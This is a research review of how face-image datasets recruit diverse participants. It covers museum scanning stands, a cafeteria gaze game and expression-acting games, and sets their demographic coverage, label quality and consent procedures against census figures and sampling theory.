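It takes 99 visitors to bring the chance of missing the group below 5%. If people from the group are only a third as likely to take part, as in the invented example, the chance of missing them with 47 participants rises to about 62%. Real visitors also arrive in families, whose members often share an ancestry. If the 47 people came from 20 families, the sample would behave more like 20 independent draws, and the chance of missing the group would be 54% even if its members were as likely to take part as everyone else.

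Volunteers for the *Toronto Ethnically Diverse face database* answered an advertisement at a Canadian university and received course credit or a small payment. Of the 271 volunteers, 199 were women, and the mean age was 21. Thirteen were Black, and only one of those was a man.

### Choosing places and hours

Venue-time sampling, also called time-location sampling, is a systematic form of walk-up recruitment. Siegfried, DeMatteis and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of a sample design for a survey of program participants*, explain how it works:

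1. List the places that the target population visits.
2. Find out when each place is open and estimate how many people come.
3. Draw places at random, then draw time windows at those places.
4. In each window, count the eligible people and invite them at a fixed interval, such as every tenth. This takes at least two staff, one to count and select and one to recruit.
5. Ask participants how often they visit the listed places, and give frequent visitors less weight, because they had more chances of selection.

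The fixed interval stops staff from choosing whoever looks approachable. The random windows stop a team from working only at times such as weekday afternoons, when many employed people are absent. The weights are needed because someone who visits weekly is about 52 times as likely to be present in a random window as someone who visits once a year.

Siegfried and colleagues used the method to recruit from a US nutrition programme for low-income mothers and young children, and 82% of those sampled enrolled. But everyone joining the programme had to visit one of its sites in person, whereas nobody has to visit a museum or a cafeteria. The researchers also had no national list of sites, and their forecasts of visitor numbers were sometimes wrong. According to *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)*, the method's main limitation is that people who rarely or never visit the listed places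 have almost no chance of selection. Recruiting for more hours at the same museum won't reach them.

For a training set, choosing good recruitment sites matters more than strict random selection, because the developer needs enough people in every demographic subgroup and does not have to estimate a population average. Recruiting at a few venues with very different crowds may work better than taking a perfect random sample at one.

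### Quotas and referrals

A quota fixes the number of participants to recruit from each group. At the invented stand, with a quota of 300 per group, A's quota would fill after about 4,900 passers-by. Staff would then turn away A's volunteers, but B's quota would still take nearly 59,000 passers-by to fill. The quota saves payments and processing but doesn't make B any easier to recruit.

A quota controls only the attributes it lists. AAPOR recounts how American pollsters who used quotas wrongly predicted the 1948 presidential election. A review found that interviewers, free to choose anyone who fitted a quota, had picked somewhat better-educated and better-off people. In the same way, a quota for Asian women over 60 could fill up with women from one country or with light skin. Adding more attributes to the quota helps, but people with some combinations of those attributes are very hard to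 find.

In *Strategies for Recruiting Migrants to Participate in a Sexual Health Survey*, Vujcich, Brown and colleagues (2022) aimed for equal numbers of men and women among African and Asian migrants in Australia. Women made up 59% of the 1,454 respondents and men about 34%. Among people recruiters approached through their own networks, men agreed about as often as women (84% against 82%). The shortage of men therefore probably arose because recruiters approached fewer of them, though some recruiters did not keep full records.

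In referral sampling, participants recruit people they know. In one version, respondent-driven sampling, each participant receives a few numbered coupons to pass on. AAPOR explains that this limit gives the chain of referrals more chance to leave the first person's circle. If everyone recruits five others, one starting person leads to over 150 participants within three rounds, most of them socially close to that person. If everyone recruits two, reaching that number takes more than six rounds. Analysts then give less weight to people with many contacts, who are easier to reach.

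People tend to know others like themselves, so a referral chain can stay within one neighbourhood or age group, and newcomers without local ties may never receive a coupon. Participants in one chain also resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independently chosen person would. This may be tolerable for a face dataset if the aim is to add people from a group with few participants, such as older women from one community. Recruiting relatives is a particular problem because their faces are alike.

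### Payment, translation and community partners

Paying people usually increases enrolment. In *And then I found $5*, a randomised test, 32.8% of people who were mailed a consent form with an unconditional payment enrolled, compared with 24.3% of those who were mailed only the form. But a payment that raises every group's enrolment rate by the same proportion doesn't change the sample's demographic mix.

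Ping and colleagues tested whether payment raises interest more in some groups than in others. Offering 20 dollars raised interest from 7% to 13% among patients from underrepresented groups and from 18% to 19% among White patients. If that difference is real, payment would raise the underrepresented groups' share of volunteers from about 7% to 12% when invitations match the pool of eligible patients. The trial was too small to be conclusive, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

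The wording of an invitation may matter as much as money. In *Effect of opt-in versus opt-out framing on trial recruitment*, 3.6% of patients enrolled after an email with opt-out framing, compared with 1% after one with opt-in framing. Among Black patients, the figures were 3.1% and 0.3%. The difference between racial groups was not significant, and so few Black patients enrolled that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

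Translating recruitment materials removes one reason for refusing, though perhaps a minor one. Reichel and Morales report that language problems prevented interviews at 5.2% of valid addresses in two German cities and 1% to 2% in two Spanish ones. Both surveys already offered translated questionnaires, so these are the losses that remained after translation. A recruitment stand with a consent form in only one language could lose many more people.

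The Australian survey used five languages, payment and recruiters from migrant organisations. At public events and venues, 37% of the eligible people approached took part, compared with 83% of those whom recruiters contacted through their own networks. Vujcich and colleagues attribute the difference largely to trust. The comparison was not randomised, and the people in a recruiter's network were already easier to persuade. Familiarity also had a drawback, since some respondents worried that the person collecting the form would read their answers. That worry could be stronger with face images, because a recruiter from the same community might recognise the person pictured.

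### Weighting and effective sample size

Weighting can correct a sample's mix after recruitment. Suppose 1,000 participants have the mix from the invented stand, and B makes up 20% of the target population. Each person from B then gets a weight of about 2.6 and each person from A about 0.87. Uneven weights make estimates less precise, and Hadfield and Konya give a formula for the loss, known as the design effect:

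$$d = \sum_i \frac{q_i^2}{p_i}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{d}$$

Here $q_i$ is a group's share of the population, $p_i$ is its share of the sample, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. The stand's 1,000 participants give an effective sample size of about 826. If B's share of the sample were 2% instead of 7.7%, the effective size would be about 377. If it were zero, the formula would divide by zero, because weighting can't represent a group with no participants.

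Weighting works only if the people who took part resemble those in the same group who did not. If the older visitors who stop to take part are unusually healthy and keen on technology, weighting them up gives them more influence but doesn't make them represent other older visitors any better. AAPOR cites a review of eight studies of volunteer web panels in which weighting removed at most about three-fifths of the bias, and sometimes more than doubled it.

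A larger sample does not correct for differences between people who take part and people who don't. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applies a formula by the statistician Meng, in which the effective sample size is roughly the fraction of the population that took part divided by the square of the correlation between taking part and whatever the survey measures. Suppose 10,000 people in a city of a million play a game that collects face images, and the correlation between playing and being missed by a face detector is only 0.01. Those 10,000 players would estimate how often the detector misses the city's residents about as accurately as 100 randomly chosen people.

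### What a game could change

A game at a stand would mainly give more passers-by a reason to stop. It might also yield more usable images, because play can continue until the picture is sharp. It can't change who walks past, and visitors still have to consent before the camera starts.

A game improves the mix only if it raises the scarce group's stopping rate by a larger factor than the other group's. If a game at the invented stand doubled both rates, B would remain at 7.7% of the sample and the team would finish in half the time. If it raised A's rate from 10% to 20% and B's from 5% to 15%, B would reach about 11%. If it raised A's rate to 25% and B's only to 8%, B would fall to about 5%.

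Studies of who plays games give some reason to expect a skewed sample. In *Ensured Energy* (2025), a Swiss study of a game about energy policy, 1,453 people launched the game and 542 finished a round. Those who engaged with it had a median age of 40, against 51 for the others. In *Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (2015), people with a strong interest in physics played a physics game significantly more than others did. Neither game involved a stand in a public place, where the crowd could also affect who plays. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026) describes the "honeypot effect", in which people already using an installation attract bystanders. If bystanders tend to join people like themselves, a game whose first players of the day are teenagers might keep attracting teenagers.

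In games, keen players also give more images than others, which the formula leaves out. If A's 608 participants each gave ten images and B's 51 each gave five, B would have 7.7% of the people but only 4% of the images. A cap on the number of images per player would prevent this.

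## Collecting face images from visitors in public places

Two research teams have collected face data from visitors to public places and published details of who took part. One scanned about 12,000 people at London's Science Museum in 2012. The other, at the University of Tokyo, set up a two-player game in a campus cafeteria for five days and recorded 47 people. Both samples covered a wider range of ages than laboratory samples usually do. The evidence on ancestry and skin tone is weaker, because few Black visitors took part in London and the Tokyo team did not ask about either.

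### Who stopped at the Science Museum stand

Allan Ponniah, a plastic surgeon, had the idea for the London project while doing research at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital. He recalls in *Researching faces* that surgeons took many of their ideals of facial proportion from white North American women, which made it hard to plan operations for patients from groups nobody had studied. He chose the museum because its visitors come from diverse backgrounds. According to BBC News' *London's Science Museum to scan visitors' faces in 3D*, he called London the perfect place to capture the diversity of the world's faces.

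At the stand, nine cameras photographed the visitor's face at the same moment, and software combined the pictures into a 3D image that the visitor could rotate on a screen. Visitors could also give the image zebra or crocodile skin. Taking part was free and needed no booking. By 3 April 2012, a week before the stand closed, 10,000 people had joined, according to Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Last chance to be part of largest database of face shapes* (2012).

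*Large Scale 3D Morphable Models* (Booth, Roussos and colleagues, 2017) reports that 52% of the 9,663 visitors who gave their age, gender and ethnicity were female. The visitors included enough White children under 7 and White adults over 50 to build a separate face model for each group. In 2017 Ponniah and researchers from Imperial College London returned to the museum to record facial expressions, and 4,700 visitors volunteered (Papaioannou, Gecer and colleagues, *MimicME*).

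The table compares both samples with the 2011 census. The census figures come from two UK government pages, *Regional ethnic diversity* and *Population of England and Wales*.

| Ethnic group | Museum, 2012 | Museum, 2017 | London | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82% | 75.4% | 59.8% | 86.0% |
| Asian | 9% | 13.0% | 18.5% | 7.5% |
| Black | 3% | 2.4% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Mixed | 5% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
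| Other | 1% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The 2012 sample was much closer to the population of England and Wales than to London's. Black people's share of the sample was less than a quarter of their share of Londoners, and Asian people's share was about half of theirs. In 2017 the Asian share was higher, but only 112 of the 4,700 volunteers were Black.

Much of the shortfall arose because people from ethnic minorities already made up a small share of the museum's visitors. Science Museum Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2011−2012* (2012) gives 2.92 million visits for the year, including 1.05 million by children under 16 and 0.93 million by people from overseas. That leaves about 937,000 visits by UK adults, of which 89,101, or 9.5%, were by adults from an ethnic minority. The true share is lower if some overseas visitors were children, because the subtraction then removes those children twice.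 By comparison, 40.2% of Londoners were Asian, Black, mixed or from another non-White group.

The stand's sample was 18% non-White, probably because it also included tourists and children. Without an ethnic breakdown of those two groups, nobody can tell whether Black visitors stopped at the stand less often than others. The census is also an imperfect benchmark, since 32% of the museum's general visitors came from overseas.

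About 2,300 of the 12,000 people scanned gave no personal details. They are unlikely to explain the shortage of Black participants, because more than half of them would have had to be Black for Black people to make up 13.3% of everyone scanned.

A small share of a very large sample can still be a useful number of people. About 290 of the 9,663 participants, or 3 percent, were Black. According to Booth and colleagues, earlier 3D face models had used at most 300 scans in total, mostly of young and middle-aged people of European descent. But relying on volume is slow. The scanning took about four months, and at that rate the stand would have needed about 14 months and more than 30,000 participants to reach 1,000 Black visitors.

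### What the scans gave the face model

Booth and colleagues used the scans to build a 3D morphable model, a statistical description of how faces vary. It consists of an average face and a list of the main ways in which real faces differ from it. Combining these in different amounts produces new faces:

$$\mathbf{X} = \bar{\mathbf{X}} + \sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{U}_i$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{X}}$ is the average shape, each $\mathbf{U}_i$ is one pattern of variation, such as a change from a narrow face to a broad one, and $\alpha_i$ sets how much of that pattern to add. A surgeon or a program can use such a model to fill in a damaged or incomplete scan with a plausible face. The model can only combine patterns found in its training scans, so it reconstructs a face poorly if those scans included no similar face.

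To build the model, software found 68 landmarks on each scan, such as the corners of the eyes, and bent a template face to match the scan. The same numbered point then marked the tip of the nose on every face. The software discarded the faces furthest from the average, on the assumption that the matching had failed, and extracted the patterns of variation from the rest. The discard rule could also remove correctly matched faces that were unusual in a mostly White sample, but it removed fewer than 1% of scans, so any harm was probably small.

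Booth and colleagues held back 400 scans for testing: 40 of Black people, 40 of Chinese people, and 80 from each of four age groups of White people (under 7, 7 to 18, 18 to 50 and over 50). They fitted their model and three existing public models to each scan and measured the distance between the scan's surface and each reconstruction.

The new model had the lowest error in all six groups, including White people aged 18 to 50, the group most like the people whose faces were used to build the older models. The older models ranked differently depending on the group tested. The Surrey model did worse than the Basel model on White faces but clearly better on Black and Chinese faces. A third model, by Brunton and colleagues, beat the Basel model in every group except White people over 50. Booth and colleagues published the errors as curves, so they give no single figure for each group's improvement.

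The gains cannot all be due to a more varied sample. The test scans came from the same stand and camera as the new model's training scans, which probably favoured it over models built with other equipment. The method of building the model also helped. When Booth and colleagues applied it to only 200 White visitors, the resulting model still clearly beat the older models on White faces. A model built from 100 visitors matched the Basel model, which used 200 people. Booth and colleagues credited the visitors' variety, but the experiment with White visitors suggests that the method could explain some or all of that result.

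Errors also fell as the number of training scans rose, though more slowly beyond a few thousand. There is no comparison between two training sets of equal size, one with Black and Chinese visitors and one without. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the 290 or so Black participants improved the results for Black faces.

Booth and colleagues built a model from Black visitors alone, and it fitted the 40 Black test faces better than the White ones. This is the most direct evidence that matching the ancestry of the people in the training and test sets matters. They also built separate models for Chinese visitors and for the four White age groups. When the models used fewer than 60 patterns of variation, fitting each person with their own group's model gave lower errors on average than using the global model. With more patterns, the global model had lower errors, possibly because the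 smaller groups had too few scans to add more useful variation.

None of the six test groups was South Asian, although people of Indian background alone made up 6.6% of Londoners, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2012). The "Asian" share of the sample is therefore weak evidence of how well the model works for Londoners of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent.

The wide age range had a modest benefit. Booth and colleagues trained a classifier to sort people into four age bands from face shape alone. With the new model's description of each face, the classifier's average precision was 0.74 and its average recall (the share of each band's members that it found) was 0.61, compared with 0.71 and 0.54 with the Basel model's description.

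### Copying expressions at the same museum

The 2017 stand recorded expressions, which were harder to label than the neutral scans of 2012 because many people cannot produce a convincing look of fear or disgust on request. Each volunteer watched a video of actors making the expressions, then watched it again and copied them while the camera recorded. This produced about 280,000 3D images, with 70 to 120 per person, covering 20 expressions. The researchers still had to pick out the peak of each expression by hand and correct the facial landmarks on 55,000 images.

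The labels record which expression a person was copying, not what they felt. Even so, having everyone copy expressions from the same video suits a stand with mixed visitors, because it requires little language and no acting experience. Every volunteer is also asked to make every expression, which avoids the skew in scraped datasets, where men make up most of the angry faces.

According to Smith in *3D models of faces developed by researchers could help in reconstruction surgery*, Imperial College had hoped for 6,000 volunteers. The stand was open from 10 April to 2 July and averaged about 56 people a day, compared with about 100 at the 2012 stand. The longer task may have put some people off, but the two stands also ran at different times of year, and the museum's crowds may have differed.

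Some scans failed because the person sat in the wrong place or hair, clothes or accessories covered part of the face. Papaioannou and colleagues trained an image generator to fill in the missing skin. This kept participants whom the team might otherwise have lost, which matters most for groups with few participants. But if the generator was trained mainly on White faces, it may fill the gaps less accurately for the 112 Black volunteers.

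Some of the same visitors also contributed to a dataset of tongue shapes. It has 1,800 scans of 700 people, according to 3dMD (2022), the company that made the cameras.

### How the Tokyo gaze game produces its labels

Researchers usually collect training pictures for gaze estimation by telling volunteers to stare at one target after another, which is tedious. Yue, Sayuda and colleagues (2024) turned the task into a word game in *Evaluating User Experience and Data Quality in Gamified Data Collection*. They took the idea from communication aids for people with motor disabilities.

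Two players sit on either side of a transparent board printed with Japanese letters, with webcams in its frame. Each player has a tablet. In the cafeteria study, a round went as follows:

1. One player, the questioner, saw a word of five or six letters. The other, the answerer, saw the same word with three letters hidden.
2. The questioner looked at a hidden letter on the board and pressed a button. After a countdown, a webcam photographed the questioner's face.
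3. The questioner checked the picture for problems such as a blink and confirmed it.
4. The answerer judged roughly where the questioner was looking and circled that area on a writing board with the same layout.
5. After all three letters, the answerer guessed the word, and the players swapped roles.

The label comes from the second step. The researchers had measured where each letter was relative to the cameras, so they could calculate the direction from the questioner's face to the letter. If the face is at point $\mathbf{o}$ and the letter at point $\mathbf{t}$, the label is

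$$\mathbf{g} = \frac{\mathbf{t}-\mathbf{o}}{\lVert \mathbf{t}-\mathbf{o} \rVert}.$$

Nobody has to annotate the picture afterwards, but the label is correct only if the questioner was looking at the letter. The game is cooperative to give the questioner a reason to look carefully, since the pair scores a point only if the answerer gets the word. In a competitive game, a player could gain by looking at the wrong letter to mislead an opponent, which would put a false label in the dataset.

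Judging exactly which letter somebody is looking at turned out to be very hard, so Yue and colleagues asked players to identify only the rough area and gave them some letters of the word as clues. The number of clues sets the difficulty. After playing, participants were split on whether reading the other person's gaze was easy, but they were consistently positive about playing again, and nobody disagreed that guessing the words was interesting.

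### Who played, and what the comparison can show

Yue and colleagues set up the game in a corner of a University of Tokyo cafeteria that is open to the public. They invited visitors to volunteer rather than recruiting them individually. For comparison, they approached students and researchers directly and had them look at 50 shrinking circles on a screen in the laboratory. All the laboratory participants and 22 of the cafeteria players wore an eye tracker, a headset that measures where a person is looking.

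| | Cafeteria game | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47 | 16 |
| Women | 20 of the 46 who answered the survey | 3 of 16 |
| Age range | 18 to 79 | 22 to 30 |
| Mean age (standard deviation) | 37.7 (14.8) | 25.5 (2.5) |
| Labels checked with an eye tracker | 65 | 792 |
| Mean label error | 3.81° | 2.69° |

The difference in age is convincing, because the standard deviation shows that ages in the cafeteria varied widely. The standard deviation does not show how many players were over 60 or 70, the ages least represented in other datasets, and nobody was under 18. The evidence on gender is weaker. Women were 20 of 46 people in one group and 3 of 16 in the other. If both methods attracted women equally well, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time in groups this small.

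It is unknown whether the game caused either difference, because the study did not invite any cafeteria visitors to take part without it. The two groups differed in place, method of invitation and task. A cafeteria open to the public has older customers with or without a game, and asking visitors there to stare at circles might have recruited a similar mix. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would collect data without game elements from visitors in public places. Until someone runs that test, the study gives stronger evidence for recruiting at a public site than for using a game.

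The game could also have narrowed the sample. Players need Japanese vocabulary, and staff explained the study and took consent in Japanese, so all participants were Japanese speakers. Versions in other languages would need their own boards and word lists. The survey asked about gender, age and line of work, but not ancestry, and the researchers did not measure skin tone. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether the game widens coverage of ancestry or skin tone.

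A two-player game may also discourage people who are alone. Lone visitors rarely showed interest, and staff paired them with a stranger or played with them. So most players probably came with someone they knew, which would reduce the variety in a sample of 47.

Collection was slow, with the team recruiting about nine people a day. Each person gave three pictures, for a total of 140 after a glitch lost one. At that pace, recruiting 1,000 people would take more than 100 days. A busier site would help, but Yue and colleagues note that a game inevitably takes longer per picture than the standard method.

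### Are the game's labels and pictures good enough?

The eye tracker measured how far each player's gaze was from the letter they were supposed to be looking at. The average error was 3.81° in the game and 2.69° in the laboratory, a significant difference (p = 0.02). One player had been looking at the tablet instead of the board. Excluding that picture lowers the game's average to 2.82°, which implies that its error was about 67°. Yue and colleagues conclude that the game's labels are otherwise comparable to the laboratory's.

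This is fair for the averages but a little generous overall. They removed an outlier only from the game's data, although five points in the laboratory data fell outside the plotted area. Their significance test also compares ranks, so one extreme value hardly affects it. Recalculating the test from the published figures without the outlier gives a p-value of about 0.03. A typical label from the game was therefore probably slightly worse than one from the laboratory, though the test overstates its certainty by treating several pictures of one person as independent. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, an error of 2.82° is about 3 centimetres, which may be acceptable for some uses.

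To test whether the pictures were useful, Yue and colleagues ran an existing gaze model on all 140. Its average error was 8.82°, notably larger than on ordinary datasets. They then fine-tuned the model on 15 of the pictures and tested it on other players, repeating this so that every player was in a test group once. The average error fell by about 10%, to 7.96°.

The improvement does not show that a wider variety of people caused it. All the pictures came from the same cameras, board and cafeteria corner, so the model may have adapted to that setting. Also, 65 of the 140 pictures show somebody wearing an eye tracker, which covers part of the area around the eyes. Yue and colleagues say this makes such pictures unsuitable for training and evaluation, yet they used them for both, presumably because they had so few others. Some of the improvement could come from the model adapting to the eye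 tracker. The laboratory session did not produce a comparable set of face pictures, so the study did not test whether 15 pictures from the game improve a model more than 15 collected in the usual way.

The high initial error could mean that the game captured conditions missing from other datasets. Some players were laughing or talking, and few studies have examined how expression relates to gaze estimation. But the worst cases also included people whose eyes were barely visible and pictures taken at the wrong moment, which are hard or useless for any model.

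A larger project would need to remove bad pictures automatically. Yue and colleagues found that the existing model's error could be used to identify the player who had looked at the tablet, since the error for that player was about six standard deviations from the average. They warn that such a filter might discard too much. If the existing model does badly on older people or people with dark skin, the filter will also tend to delete the pictures that the dataset lacks and that varied recruitment was meant to add. The game's confirmation step was meant to catch bad pictures on the spot, but players missed some errors.

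### Consent, bystanders and other public sites

A camera in a public place can record people who have not agreed to be recorded. In Tokyo, the team placed a large screen behind the game to keep other customers out of the background. They put up posters announcing the experiment at the cafeteria entrance and beside the booth, and another warning that filming was under way. At least two staff members were always there to give anyone interested a handout and explain that the cameras would record faces and that the pictures might go into a public dataset for non-commercial research. They accepted only people who signed a form. The university's ethics committee approved the procedure.

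Afterwards, a few players still did not agree that they were unafraid of researchers using their face for AI. One said they would not mind researchers they knew using the pictures but would feel uncomfortable if strangers did. That is a problem for a public dataset, because almost everyone who uses it will be a stranger to the people in it. Yue and colleagues concede that written explanations are probably not enough and that a permanent installation would need a better way to explain how researchers will use the images.

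Visitors to the London stand in 2012 also signed a form, and children needed a parent's consent. Of the 1.05 million visits by under-16s that year, about 257,000 were in formal education groups, usually without a parent present. Unless schools collected forms in advance, the stand would have missed those children, some of whom probably came from families that seldom visit museums.

Both London collections had medical aims, but researchers and companies also proposed other uses. BBC News reported in 2012 that hospitals would use the data to improve treatment for patients with disfigurements. In 2017, Smith listed face recognition and lie detection among the possible applications. 3dMD said in *2017 facial expression experiment at the science museum london* (2017) that taking part would help improve facial recognition. Visitors willing to help surgeons might refuse to let their images be used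 to develop lie detection.

The 2012 team published its face models, which are statistical summaries, but not the scans. The 2017 team offers its recordings for non-commercial research under a signed agreement. Recordings are more useful to other researchers than models, but they show recognisable faces, which people cannot change if a copy leaks.

A trial in Fukui Prefecture, Japan, notified visitors instead of collecting signed consent. *An examination of applicability of face recognition sensors in public facilities* (2020) describes nine sensors that detected faces and estimated attributes such as age. They were placed at three town hall entrances, a public bathhouse and its souvenir shop. The team announced the project at a trade fair, where it also asked visitors for their opinions. During the three-month trial, the team put up posters and marked the area each sensor covered so that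 people could avoid it.

Relying on people to avoid the marked area is a weak way to get consent at a town hall, because they may have to go there and may not notice a poster until they are already in view. Refusals also go unrecorded, since nobody counts the people who walk around the area. The sensors estimate people's attributes, so the resulting counts would have the same kind of errors as other automatic labels.

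Researchers at the Museum of Fine Arts in Nancy, France, recorded visitors' behaviour rather than their faces, with individual consent. They approached visitors on arrival, explained the study and asked them to sign a form, according to *BIRD* (2026). The questionnaires were optional, which respects visitors' privacy but can leave gaps like the one in London, where a fifth of the people scanned gave no details.

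The largest museum samples consist of eye-movement recordings, not face images. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) reuses recordings that Linka and colleagues made of 12,056 museum visitors looking at everyday scenes. Another dataset it uses, GazeBase, has 322 students. Museums can supply far more people than a typical campus study, but people may agree to eye-movement recording more readily than to a picture of their face, because it reveals less about them.

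## Expression games played at home or online

Anyone with a suitable device can play a phone or web game at home and send in pictures, whereas a recruitment stand reaches only the people who walk past it. Most such games collect facial expressions. As in the Tokyo gaze game, play produces both the picture and its label, but no researcher has to be in the room.

### How play produces a labelled picture

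The game shows a prompt, such as a cartoon of a frightened face, and the player acts it out in front of a camera. The prompt becomes the picture's label. Players often don't make the prompted expression, so researchers need to discard pictures that don't match their labels, using either software that scores the player or people who check the results.

Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues (2019), in *Labeling images with facial emotion and the potential for pediatric healthcare*, measured how often children's expressions in a charades game didn't match the prompt. Researchers at Stanford University designed the game, GuessWhat, mainly for autistic children. A parent holds a phone to their forehead with the screen facing the child, the child acts out the prompt, and the parent guesses it. Tilting the phone forward awards a point and brings up a new prompt. The front camera films the 90-second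 session. If the parent uploads the video, a log of the prompts and their timing is sent with it, so software can label each frame with the prompt shown at that moment.

Eight autistic boys played the game in a laboratory, and two people labelled 1,350 frames from three of the sessions. Only about 35% of the frames matched the prompt. Children need a moment to interpret a new prompt, and their faces relax before the next one. Ignoring the first 0.8 seconds and last 1.2 seconds of each prompt raised the share to 40%.

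Kalantarian and colleagues then discarded frames if a commercial emotion classifier gave the prompted expression a probability below set cut-offs, all 10% or less. The share of correct frames reached 94% for disgust and 92% for surprise but stayed low for anger and happiness. They kept the cut-offs low because they did not trust existing classifiers, which were trained mostly on adults. A stricter filter would have deleted more of the children's faces that such software classifies poorly.

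### What GuessWhat added for children

In *Improved Digital Therapy for Developmental Pediatrics Using Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence*, Washington, Kalantarian and colleagues (2022) used the game to collect training data on a larger scale. They advertised on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter and contacted families from earlier studies. Parents shared 2,155 videos of 456 children.

Nine annotators aged 15 to 24 went through 106,001 frames and found one of seven expressions in 39,968 of them. The other frames had no complete face, no clear emotion or an expression outside the seven. When annotators disagreed about a frame, the researchers labelled it with the prompted expression if at least one annotator had chosen it, and otherwise dropped the frame. For instance, a frame prompted as fear counted as fear even if two people saw surprise and only one saw fear. Labelling therefore took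 considerable work, since people had to look at every frame and rejected more than 60% of them.

To test whether the frames were useful, Washington and colleagues trained the same network on different sets of images. The public images came from two small laboratory sets and from AffectNet, the web-scraped set in which most faces appear White, which supplied 30,000. They tested the network on CAFE, a set of photographs of racially diverse children aged 2 to 8. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy rates for the seven expressions, so a common expression counts no more than a rare one.

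| Training images | Balanced accuracy on all of CAFE | Balanced accuracy on CAFE's clearer faces |
|---|---|---|
| Public images only | 52.5% | 65.3% |
| Game frames only | 64.1% | not reported |
| Both | 66.9% | 79.1% |

The game frames alone gave better results than a public collection of roughly similar size, so the gain did not come only from having more pictures. Age is the most likely reason, because the public images showed mostly adults. A later experiment by the same group supports this. In *Training and Profiling a Pediatric Facial Expression Classifier for Children*, Banerjee, Mutlu and colleagues (2023) trained a smaller network on images of children only, and it reached 60.6% accuracy on CAFE, compared with 53.4% when they trained it on images of adults only. They had nearly three times as many images of children as of adults, but the children's images were of worse quality.

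The 66.9% score in the 2022 study may be somewhat higher than the model would get on new pictures, because the test set could influence the training labels. Washington and colleagues offered a cash prize to the annotator whose labels produced the classifier that did best on CAFE, and told annotators each week how their classifiers were doing. The test also does not show how well the classifier works for autistic children, the game's main intended users, because all the children in CAFE are neurotypical, according to Banerjee and colleagues.

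The headline figures also overstate how many children the model learned from. Neutral faces came from 87 children, happy faces from 73, sad faces from 31 and angry faces from 28. Happy and neutral frames made up 74% of the total, while only 643 frames (1.6%) showed anger.

### Who was in the GuessWhat data

Washington and colleagues report that 267 children played the game's emotion category and shared a video, of whom 141 were boys, 75 were girls and 51 did not specify a gender. The game's focus on autism probably explains much of this imbalance, since doctors diagnose autism more often in boys. The table compares these children with the 114 in a cleaned set of 21,456 GuessWhat frames that Banerjee and colleagues used a year later. The last column gives counts calculated from their published percentages.

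| Race or ethnicity | Shared an emotion video (2022) | In the cleaned frames (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 100 | 63 |
| Hispanic | 36 | 14 |
| East Asian | 16 | 11 |
| Black | 16 | 3 |
| South Asian | 14 | none listed |
| Southeast Asian | 7 | 2 |
| Arab, Native American or Pacific Islander | 18 | 3 |
| Not given | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 267 | 114 |

The 267 children were fairly varied in race and ethnicity. Of the 207 whose families reported it, 48% were White and only 8% were Black. These shares are uncertain because the other 60 children's families gave no answer.

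The cleaned set was much less varied. If its 114 children were among the 267, which neither paper states, the researchers kept frames from 63% of the White children but only 31% of the children from other listed groups. Darker or blurrier videos, expressions that annotators found harder to read, or a change in how the team recorded ethnicity could explain the difference. An audit that counted only the families who signed up would miss this difference.

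Washington and colleagues do not break down errors by race. In one results heading, they refer to a part of CAFE balanced by race, gender and emotion, but they give no figures for it. Banerjee and colleagues report accuracy by ethnicity for a network trained on the cleaned GuessWhat frames and 12 public datasets. It correctly classified 68.7% of images of European American children, 66.1% of Asian, 65.7% of Latino, 61.3% of African American and 57.1% of South Asian children.

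Banerjee and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the shortage of African American and South Asian people in their training data. That is plausible, but they had only 112 test images of South Asian children, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points. They also did not report results by ethnicity for a network trained without the game frames. The game clearly helped a model recognise children's expressions, but nobody has shown whether it narrowed or widened the gap between ethnic groups.

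The collection has continued, and its players remain unusual. In *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Huynh, Kline and colleagues (2025) describe more than 3,000 videos from 382 children. That is fewer children than in 2022, and they do not explain the drop. Among the videos that passed their quality checks, those of autistic children outnumbered the rest 17 to 1. Of the 285 children in the final analysis, 76 were girls and only two were older than 12. The researchers had no location for about half of the children, and most of the others lived in the United States.

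A few children, whom Huynh and colleagues call "superusers", contributed dozens of videos each. A model trained on all the videos did little better than guessing on children it had not learned from, so the researchers kept at most two videos per autistic child. They had also selected videos for brightness and sharpness, which left 288 of the 382 children. Selecting for brightness could exclude children with dark skin more often, but the researchers had no skin tone data to check this. They plan to collect it.

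### Two games for adults

Li, Tsangouri and colleagues (2016), in *A Recursive Framework for Expression Recognition*, built a web game to collect more varied expressions, because image searches return plenty of happy faces but few disgusted or frightened ones. In the game, icons showing expressions fall towards a village like bombs, and the player destroys each one by making the matching face. A webcam sends one picture a second to a classifier trained on web images. If the classifier finds the right expression, the player scores and the server saves the picture with its label.

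The game produced a dataset of 15,455 pictures, called GaMo, in a month. Its most common expression had twice as many pictures as its rarest, compared with 3.7 times as many in the web images. Li and colleagues could even out the expressions by showing the rarer icons more often, but they had no similar control over who played. The players were students in their own department at City College in New York, more than a hundred on one version of the game and 74 on another. Li and colleagues do not report the players' ages, genders or ethnicities. GaMo is thus more balanced in its expressions but comes from much the same narrow group as a campus laboratory study.

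The classifier that awards points also determines which pictures are kept. Suppose two equally large groups make the same number of attempts, but the software recognizes one group's expressions less well and accepts 60% of its attempts, compared with 80% of the other's. That group would then supply 43% of the pictures instead of half. If researchers retrain the software on those pictures and run the game again, the shortage could persist or grow. Players who keep losing may also give up.

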